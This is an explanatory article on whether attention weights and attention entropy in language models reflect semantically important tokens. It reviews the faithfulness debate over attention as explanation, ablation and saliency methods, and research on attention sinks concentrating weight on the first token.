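# Whether attention patterns in language models track semantically important content

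## What attention weights and attention entropy measure

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At many points in its computation, it calculates what share of information each token should take from each token accessible to it. These shares, called attention weights, lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each token taking in information. A few lines of code can display them as a heat map over the text.

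Readers may take strong colour in such heat maps as a sign that the model is focusing on what matters. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and noted that many of the patterns in their own model seemed related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Whether strong colour does mark important content depends on how the weights arise and what the network does with them afterwards.

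### How an attention head works

The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table (512 numbers in the original transformer, up to tens of thousands in large models). An attention head is a unit that moves information between these vectors. From the vector x_i at each position i it computes three shorter ones, using three learned matrices:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

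These are the query, the key and the value. To update position i, the head compares the query there with the key at every position j. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), which the head divides by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

Vaswani and colleagues added the division for a practical reason. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. Longer vectors would therefore give more extreme scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into weights:

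a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

The exponential makes every weight positive and the division makes them sum to 1. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j. For all positions at once, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

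A layer runs many heads in parallel. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, with 64-entry keys, in stacks of 6 layers. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained three-billion-parameter models, one of which has 32 heads with 128-entry keys in each layer that attends to the full text. After the heads, a feed-forward layer transforms each position separately.

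Each of these parts adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, concluded from this that where a head reads from is separable from what it reads. Queries and keys determine the location, while the value matrix and an output matrix W_O determine the content. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the split with a text that has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and now reaches "Aunt" again. In one kind of head, the query-key part picks out the earlier "Sally", and the output-value part carries information from there to the current position. A heat map shows only the query-key part, so a token can have a large weight on the map but add very little to the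 head's output because its value vector is tiny.

The softmax responds only to differences between scores, which a heat map of the weights doesn't show. Four tokens that all score 5 get a weight of 0.25 each, and so do four tokens that all score −5, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same amount. A weight of 0.7 therefore means that a token scored higher than the others, but it may still have been a poor match for the query. No set of finite scores can give every token a weight of zero. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains that when nothing in the text is relevant to a query, the head must still distribute a total weight of 1, and much of it tends to go to an attention sink, usually the first token, whatever the text is about.

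An experiment in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) links this to the rule that weights must sum to 1. A single-head model put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever its task required no action. A version with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, did the task about as well with first-token weights near zero. Some newer models loosen the rule. Each head in the GPT-OSS family has an extra learned score that belongs to no token, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1, though *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that weight still concentrates on the first token in these models.

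### Attention entropy

Researchers often want one number for how concentrated a head's attention is, and the usual choice is the entropy of its weights:

H = −Σ_j a_j ln a_j

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. H is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln N, when N tokens share the weight equally.

Attention entropy depends only on the weights, not on which tokens receive them, so low entropy is equally compatible with attention to the subject of a sentence and attention to its punctuation. Suppose a text has four tokens, "The dam burst" and a comma, and a head gives "dam" a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The large weight contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.25 and each small one contributes 0.23, so the entropy H is 0.94 nats, against a maximum of ln 4 = 1.39. That is about as concentrated as an even split over 2.6 tokens. If the comma gets the 0.7 and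 "dam" gets 0.1, H is still 0.94, because the sum contains the same four terms.

Tokui and colleagues make the same point about relevance and give an example. Among their smaller models, those with 256-entry and 512-entry heads had similar average entropy after long-context training, but averaged 35.5 and 41.2 out of 100, respectively, on a set of tests that mostly require finding information in long texts. The gap is suggestive at best, because there were only three training runs of each model and scores varied by several points between runs. The swapped-comma argument rests on arithmetic and doesn't depend on this result.

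Entropy figures also depend on choices that have nothing to do with meaning. The maximum entropy grows with the length of the text, from 1.39 nats for four tokens to 6.9 for a thousand, so *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides H by ln N by default. It also averages the weights of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy, which can change the result substantially. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, each has an entropy of 0, but their averaged weights have an entropy of 0.69. The first token alone can also strongly affect the figure. For a LLaMA model with eight billion parameters, *Contribution Weights* (2026) gives an average entropy of 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it.

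### Content tokens, function tokens and what a position holds

Testing whether attention tracks meaning requires a way to classify tokens. Studies of language models commonly use the linguistic distinction between content words and function words. Content words are nouns, verbs and the words that modify them, and they carry most of the meaning, according to *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024). Function words, such as determiners, conjunctions and prepositions, supply the grammatical structure, and studies usually group punctuation with them. Some studies classify tokens with an automatic part-of-speech tagger. Others use a fixed list, like the one in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which consists of three articles, ten prepositions and six punctuation marks. Both methods are rough. For example, grammars commonly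 count "not" as a function word, even though deleting it reverses the meaning of a sentence.

Some older evidence suggests that content words matter to a language model's predictions. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) tested a model from before transformers became dominant. Dropping content words from as near as five tokens before the predicted word raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 65%. Beyond 20 tokens back, only content words made a difference.

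In a transformer, a token's label is a poorer guide to what the vector at its position represents, because after one layer of attention that vector also contains information from other positions. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from these mixed vectors.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much information from different tokens is mixed in the internal vectors of BERT, an early transformer whose heads attend both forwards and backwards. They calculated how sensitive each vector was to a small change in each input token, and expressed the sensitivities as shares. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Yet a simple linear map of the last layer's vectors, followed by a search for the nearest match within the sentence, still recovered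 93% of the original tokens. A vector can therefore still reveal which word it started from when most of what shaped it came from other tokens. The percentages are for BERT on short inputs (58 tokens on average) and can't be assumed to hold for current models, but the mixing itself follows from the architecture.

Tokens with the least meaning of their own may gather the most information from their surroundings. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) combined a single token's internal vectors across layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct all the preceding text from the result. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, determiners and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda et al., 2026) reports a compatible result for two text-generating models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. It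 tracked which other tokens' vectors lay closest to a given token's vector. In the middle layers, determiners, pronouns and prepositions had the neighbours that had changed most since the first layer.

A comma's vector can contain information that the model does not use. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence of use, from models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. It identifies a single direction in the models' internal vectors that tracks whether text is positive or negative. When this direction was removed everywhere while a model classified film reviews, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing it only at the commas caused a 36% loss, nearly half as much, which shows that the classification relied on sentiment the commas had collected from the words before them.

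A strong attention weight on a comma can mean that the head is reading a summary of the preceding clause, or that it is placing unneeded attention there. The two cases look identical on a heat map.

### Three questions about an attention pattern

The claim that a model attends to semantically important content can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them gives little support to the others.

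The claim that attention tracks important content can mean that attention goes to the tokens a reader would consider important, either because they carry the subject matter or because they belong to the passage with the answer. Researchers can test this by inspection, which involves recording the attention weights over many texts and adding up the share that goes to nouns, commas or the relevant sentence. Because the vector at each position holds information about more than its own token, they often need to use probing as well, in which they train a small classifier to find out what information a vector contains.

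The claim that attention tracks important content can also be about what causes a head to attend to that content. A head might attend to a name because its keys encode that the token is a name, because the token comes first in the text, or because it follows a full stop. Only the first of these causes involves meaning. Inspecting the weights cannot separate the causes when they occur together, as they often do, but a researcher can change the queries or keys and check whether the attention weights change. One way to do this is to adapt activation patching, which Tigges and colleagues used to study effects on a model's output. A researcher runs the model on "This movie was great" and on "This movie was terrible", then copies an internal vector from one run into the other. If the copied vector is a key and the head's attention shifts, something encoded in that key was drawing the attention.

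Finally, the claim can be about whether the output depends on the attended material. A token is important in this sense if the model would have answered differently without it, whether or not a reader would have picked it out. The test is ablation: remove a token, a head or a vector and measure the change. For a single input token, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, write the effect as

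f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0)

where f is the model's score for a given answer and x_i is the token's input vector. Researchers may also replace a component's output with its average over many texts, which disturbs the network less than a zero does, or remove only one direction from it, as in the sentiment experiment.

Ablation can also mislead. Bastings and Filippova point out that an altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because something important is missing. The deletion tests by Razzhigaev and colleagues show how hard this is to rule out. Llama-3-8B scored 43.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Removing common function words from the questions lowered its score to 36.5%, and removing punctuation lowered it to 41.9%. The deleted tokens may have been storing context, but English without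 "the" and "of" is also unusual, which could itself have lowered the score. Razzhigaev and colleagues then had GPT-4o delete only the words and punctuation it judged unnecessary to the meaning. The score still fell, to 40.3%, which makes strange text a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant even though removing both would do real damage.

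Different attention weights can also produce the same output. If one token's value vector equals the average of two others, a head can move 0.2 of its weight from that token to the other two, 0.1 each, without changing the result. Brunner and colleagues proved that such rearrangements generally exist once a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. For BERT's 64-entry value vectors and a text of 128 tokens, the weights could shift in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output. The proof does not show that the model's queries and keys could ever produce these alternative weights. Still, a difference between two heat maps does not necessarily mean that the head's output differs.

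### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model's answer is faithful if it matches how the model actually arrived at that answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that interpretability research keeps confusing the two. Its example is an invented system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

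Judging a heat map as comprehension because it is bright on nouns, or as noise because it is bright on commas, is a judgement of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since a person who could already tell how the model works would not need the explanation. Heat maps are usually tested by erasure, where deleting the highest-scoring tokens should change the output and deleting the lowest-scoring ones should not. Attention weights are at a disadvantage by that standard because, as Bastings and Filippova describe, they record only one intermediate step, over vectors that may already have mixed in other tokens. An importance score for the input has to cover the whole computation from the first layer to the answer.

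Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and task, rather than whether it is perfectly faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some inputs, so a single counterexample proves little. They allow that the same method might work for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but fail for question answering.

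## The first tests: changing attention in text classifiers

The argument over whether attention weights explain a model's output intensified in 2019. It was mostly about recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, not transformers. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that they could often change the attention weights in these models drastically and still get the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this did not rule out attention as an explanation. Much of the disagreement arises because such a model may need its single attention layer to do very little.

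### A classifier with one attention layer

The typical model in this debate chose between two labels, such as positive and negative for a film review. A bidirectional LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, reads the text forwards and backwards and produces a state h_t for each token. The attention layer gives each state a weight a_t and adds up the states in those proportions. A final layer with a learned vector θ converts the sum into a probability. Leaving out a constant, the calculation is

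ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t a_t h_t) = σ(Σ_t a_t z_t),  where z_t = θ · h_t

and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each z_t is the verdict that the state at position t would give by itself, and the output depends only on the weighted average of these verdicts. There is one set of weights per text, so a heat map can look like a complete account of the decision. But h_t is not the token itself, because the LSTM has already mixed in information from the rest of the text.

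Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven two-way classification tasks. The texts included IMDB film reviews, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, and hospital discharge summaries with or without a diagnosis code for diabetes. They also trained models on question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

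### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

If attention weights show which tokens produced the output, they should roughly agree with other measures of each token's influence. Jain and Wallace compared them with two, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in a token, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a single token is removed. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of tokens both measures put in the same order. It is 1 for full agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

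On the IMDB reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so roughly two pairs of words in three were in the same order under both measures. On the newsgroup posts, it averaged 0.08 for baseball and 0.13 for hockey, barely better than chance. Agreement between attention and leave-one-out was about as weak or weaker, with τ at 0.30 to 0.31 for the reviews and 0.05 to 0.14 for the posts.

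Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each token separately, and the correlation (τ) between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that much of the mismatch arises before the attention layer, when the LSTM spreads information across positions, and that the error is in treating the weight on an LSTM state as a weight on the word at that position.

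Most tokens in a long review are irrelevant, and the noise in their ranking lowers Kendall's τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness, but point out that the same noise affected gradients and leave-one-out, which still agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing and directed their reply at the rest.

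### Shuffling the weights and searching for different ones

Jain and Wallace next changed the weights directly. For each text, they kept the states fixed, shuffled the weights among the tokens 100 times and recorded the median change in output. The model gave one review, which contained the words "what a waste of time", a 0.01 probability of being positive, and "waste" stood out on the heat map. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Every dataset had texts where one token had a large weight but shuffling hardly changed the output.

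They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different tokens. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the "waste of time" review, they found weights that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01.

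The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling often changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights close to the original ones. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few tokens in those records are close to conclusive, and that without them the model has no other evidence to use.

The search succeeds so often because, by the formula for ŷ, any weights that give the same average of the z_t give the same output. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and therefore 179 weights, which must satisfy only two equations, one making them sum to 1 and one keeping the average the same. That leaves 177 independent directions in which to change the weights, as long as none becomes negative. If the LSTM has encoded the "negative" classification at every position in the review, the z_t are all similar, and almost any weights give nearly the same output.

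These results don't show that the model left its actual weights unused. Suppose the states at "waste" and "was" both have z = −4, and the model puts 0.6 of its weight on "waste". Moving that 0.6 to "was" would not change the output, but in the original run 60% of the sum still came through the position of "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter put this objection as "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". The experiments do refute a stronger reading of the heat map, that the model would have answered differently if it had attended elsewhere.

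### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, and had searched for alternative weights separately for each text. No trained model had produced these alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests on six of the two-way classification tasks.

To test whether the models needed attention at all, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained versions that always gave every state equal weight. They scored these with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model finds more of the positive cases and raises fewer false alarms. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. The loss was large only on diabetes, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news-type datasets from the later tests because,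 they argued, attention cannot explain the output of a model that does not need it. That is fair, but it concedes a good deal to Jain and Wallace, since a reader can't tell from a heat map whether equal weights would have worked as well.

To measure how much attention varies by chance, they next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were similar each time for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes. This variation makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable, and any single heat map for those patients less informative.

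The most demanding test was to train a whole model to imitate the original's outputs while attending differently. For each text, its training minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(a_a ‖ a_b)

where a marks the new model and b the original, TVD is the distance between their outputs, KL is a measure of how much their weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training favours different weights. On IMDB, one such model reached an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original, with an average divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On diabetes, a similar divergence came with a drop in F1 to 0.690. Searching text by text had overstated how freely the weights can change, because it reached larger differences for the same change in output. Still, on some tasks two trained models can classify equally well and attend to mostly different positions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say that this should give pause to anyone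 who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

Finally, they gave frozen attention weights to a simpler model that processes each token on its own. If the weights pick out informative tokens, this model should do well. The table gives its F1 on the positive class with weights from four sources.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Learned by the simple model | Taken from the LSTM | Taken from the adversarial model |
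|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the LSTM's attention favors words that indicate the label, but it does not test whether the LSTM's own output depended on those words. The adversarial weights performed poorly in the simple model, but they could still be faithful to the model that produced them. That model may have based its prediction on states at uninformative words, where the LSTM had stored the relevant information, and the simple model has no such states.

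### Removing what the model attended to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify the states that matter to the final layer, whatever those states contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers had five or ten classes, and some used a final attention layer over whole sentences.

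In those sentence-level models, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in about 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. This is partly because documents can be redundant. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight needed fewer than a random order in many cases, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often needed fewer still. In each of the 16 models that mixed context into the states before applying attention, the gradient ranking did better on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the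 attention ranking. In models that attended directly to the word vectors, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This matches what Jain and Wallace found with a different kind of test when they removed the LSTM.

The evidence against attention from these removal tests is harder to dismiss than the evidence from the search for alternative weights, because the tests act on the states the model was using and compare attention with another ranking. But they cover only classification, and only models that build one output vector from the whole text.

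### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should use attention for this purpose. In most of the papers they reviewed, the aim was to find out which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a developer who needs a faithful answer more than a plausible one. Input-saliency methods exist for exactly that. One of them, gradient×input, gives token i the score

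∇_{x_i} f(x) · x_i

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the token's vector, and multiplying it by the vector estimates how much the token contributes to the output. This score is a first-order approximation to the effect of replacing the vector with zeros, and one backward pass computes it for every token. Convenience is therefore a weak argument for attention. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

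They did not endorse a particular method. They noted that some saliency methods give unreliable results and that per-token scores cannot describe how tokens interact. They also considered the role of attention inside a model a legitimate research subject in its own right.

Later results for transformers support them only in part. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared importance scores in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They masked tokens at random, with probabilities based on each method's scores, keeping the same expected number of tokens for every method. When they kept the high-scoring tokens, last-layer attention preserved the output about as well as four gradient-based methods did, and all five beat random scores. When they removed the high-scoring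 tokens, the gradient methods clearly did better in one model (0.86 to 0.89, against 0.77 for attention and 0.78 for random scores). In the other model, every method and the random scores fell between 0.49 and 0.52. The argument that attention is the wrong tool for measuring input importance still holds, but gradients are not a dependable standard to judge it by.

### What carries over to transformers

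The finding that the weights hardly matter does not hold in general. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) had already cast doubt on it for recurrent networks outside single-text classification. Training with equal weights lowered the accuracy of single-text classifiers by about half a percentage point on average, but on natural language inference accuracy fell by 41.8 points, from 75.7% to 33.9%.

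That second figure is weak evidence because, in their inference model, the second sentence could influence the answer only by changing the attention weights over the first. With equal weights, the second sentence had no effect, and the model was left guessing among three labels. Translation is a better test because the model still received an average of the source sentence when the weights were equal. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 31.3 to 20.9.

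Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled attention weights in BERT and in a transformer for translation. Performance fell substantially on every kind of task, including single-text classification. One reason to expect this is that attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, whereas in an LSTM classifier the recurrent connections do this and attention only pools the results.

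In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested whether models need attention that responds to the text. They replaced the weights of every head in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with that head's average weights over many texts, so that each position attended to the same other positions whatever the text. They left the models otherwise unchanged and trained small classifiers on the models' internal vectors. Scores fell by only 8% on average, and replacing half of the heads made little difference. In the smaller RoBERTa model, the score for recognising names fell from 0.92 to 0.89 with averaged weights, but to 0.57 with the heads switched off. Most of attention's contribution to that task came from fixed patterns, such as attending to neighbouring tokens, which averaging preserves but shuffling destroys. The score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical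 fell further, from 0.47 to 0.31, and the stronger models lost more than the weaker ones. All of these models process text in both directions, and none of the tasks involved generating text, so the 8% may not hold for current language models.

The warning about mixed states does apply to text-generating models, and alternative weights exist there too, as Brunner and colleagues proved for a single head. Neither point establishes whether a given model's output depends on its attention. To test this, researchers have since forced attention onto chosen tokens in text-generating models, as in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*.

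Transformers also require a choice that the LSTM classifiers did not, because they have many attention heads, each with its own heat map. The smaller BERT model has 144 heads and the larger one 384. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, showed that this choice matters a lot. They gave five text-generating models passages with planted false facts, such as a Welsh football club having its headquarters in Ankara, and looked at cases where the model repeated the planted answer. They checked how high each method ranked the answer token in the passage, scoring 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

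With two competing passages, the attention of the most influential head in the last layer averaged 0.162. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, averaged 0.436. The best result, 0.526, also came from attention, but from the head in any layer that did most to favour the given answer over its rival. To find that head, Sun and colleagues had to estimate each head's contribution to the output, which they could not do from the attention weights alone.

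## Attention that piles up on the first token

In most heads of a text-generating model, the first token dominates the attention heat map. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that this token often receives the largest attention weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. This makes the map look sharply focused, even though the focus has almost nothing to do with the text.

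### How the sink came to light

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) were trying to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so memory use grows with the text. They tried keeping only the most recent ones, using Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158, which means the model had stopped working. Perplexity fell to 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead.

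The opening tokens of a book can hardly matter much to a sentence thousands of tokens later. To check whether their content mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with newlines, and perplexity was 5.60. The model needed tokens in those positions, but it made little difference which tokens they were.

The collapse results from how the softmax normalizes attention weights. In Llama-2-7B, heads in all but the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token, so its score contributed much of the softmax denominator. If a token has a weight of 0.9 and its key is removed from the cache, every other weight becomes ten times larger, and the head adds much more content from tokens it had almost ignored. The effect varies by model. Dropping the first tokens raised perplexity from 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B, and from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B.

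### How much weight the first token takes

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed the measure that later work has mostly adopted. For each head, they average the attention weight on the first token across all positions in a text, and they count the head as having a sink if the average exceeds 0.3. A model's sink rate is the share of its heads with a sink. On texts of 64 tokens, the rate was 77% for GPT2-XL, 92% for LLaMA2-7B, 97% for Mistral-7B and 99% for LLaMA3-8B.

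Gu and colleagues then fed the models meaningless text made of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The rates fell only to 70%, 90%, 75% and 91%. When the text was a single token repeated 64 times, the rate dropped to zero in all of these models except GPT2-XL. They proved that, with the position encoding that the other three models use, identical tokens at the start of a text have identical internal vectors. Each copy is then as good a sink as the first, so the attention weight spreads over all of them.

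The threshold of 0.3 is arbitrary, and a stricter one gives different results. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) required an average weight of 0.8 and found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The average weight on the first token can also be reported directly, without a threshold. *Contribution Weights* reports 0.63 for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 0.71 for one with eight billion.

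### Other tokens that become sinks

The first token is the usual sink in models that generate text from left to right, but other architectures have sinks elsewhere. Many heads in BERT attend to the markers that open and separate its input sentences, and some deeper heads attend to full stops. In NLLB-200, a translation model for many languages, the heads that attend to the source sentence put about 83% of their weight on its end marker and about 12% on content tokens, according to *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026). In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, the sinks move from step to step. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that they often fall on blank placeholders or white space.

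A measure that covers only the first token can miss some of the attention that goes to sinks, even in left-to-right models. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, ran eleven model families on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. In several Qwen models and in DeepSeek-14B, they found tokens that behaved normally in the early layers and became sinks partway through the network. In DeepSeek-14B this happened at layer 22, to tokens as far into the text as position 9,530. That layer's feed-forward component gave them vectors pointing in almost the same direction as the first token's vector. These secondary sinks usually fell on uninformative tokens, lasted between 2 and 22 layers, and appeared where the first token's share of attention was lowest.

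Changes to the training data can also move the main sink. Gu and colleagues trained small models of about 60 million parameters, in which 18% of heads normally had a sink on the first token. When every training text began with a random token, the figure rose to 27%. When the first two tokens were both random, the sink moved to the second token, where 14% of heads had one, compared with 2% for the first. Putting a fixed token in the second or third position of every training text moved the sink to that position. These results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that the sink token receives attention because of its meaning.

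### Why a sink makes attention look focused

A sink lowers a head's attention entropy, and simple algebra separates its effect from that of the other tokens. Let s be the weight on the sink, and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1, b_j = a_j / (1 − s). Substituting a_j = (1 − s) b_j into the entropy formula gives

H = H_b(s) + (1 − s) H′

where H_b(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the entropy of the two-way split between the sink and everything else, and H′ is the entropy of the rescaled weights b_j.

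Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90 and three other tokens 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. The total entropy H is 0.43 nats, which looks like sharp attention. Rescaled to sum to 1, the three small weights become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their entropy H′ is 1.09 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens, so the head spreads its attention almost evenly across the tokens that belong to the text.

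The factor (1 − s) also limits how much H depends on the distribution of attention among the other tokens, so low entropy in a head with a large sink mostly reflects the size of the sink. With s fixed at 0.90 and three other tokens, H is 0.33 if one of them takes all the remaining weight and 0.43 if they share it equally. These opposite patterns of attention to the text differ by only a tenth of a nat. Lowering s from 0.90 to 0.80, with the remaining weight shared equally, raises H from 0.43 to 0.72.

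*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives a matching split for the head's output. The sink's value vector is usually close to zero, so the output is approximately

o ≈ (1 − s) Σ_j b_j v_j

with the sum running over the other tokens. The sink weight therefore works as a volume control, and the rescaled weights b_j determine the mixture. Someone who wants to know what a head selects from the text should look at H′, and someone who wants to know how strongly the head acts should look at s. The ordinary entropy H blends the two.

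Measurements on trained models show how large the effect is. The average entropies in *Contribution Weights*, from text on educational web pages, are these:

| Llama model | Entropy with the first token | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.40 | 2.42 |
| 3 billion | 1.21 | 2.54 |
| 8 billion | 1.21 | 2.61 |

For the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures correspond to attention split evenly over about 3.4 and 13.6 tokens. The 8B model appears to attend more sharply than the 1B model when the first token is included, but its attention is more diffuse when that token is excluded. Comparing models by ordinary attention entropy can therefore rank them in the wrong order if their sinks differ in strength.

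### Spare weight and keys that act as biases

Xiao and colleagues explained the sink as the place where a head puts spare weight when nothing in the text matches its query. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. Barbero and colleagues examined an attention head in Gemma 7B that fits this explanation. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the start token, a marker that many models place before every text. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token has the smallest, so the head has a large effect after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

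The single-head experiment with ReLU attention suggested that the sum-to-1 rule is the cause, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* supports this with a proof. On a task where a model must do nothing until a trigger appears, any one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention weight on a fixed token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the paper proves only that at least one layer must do this at some position.

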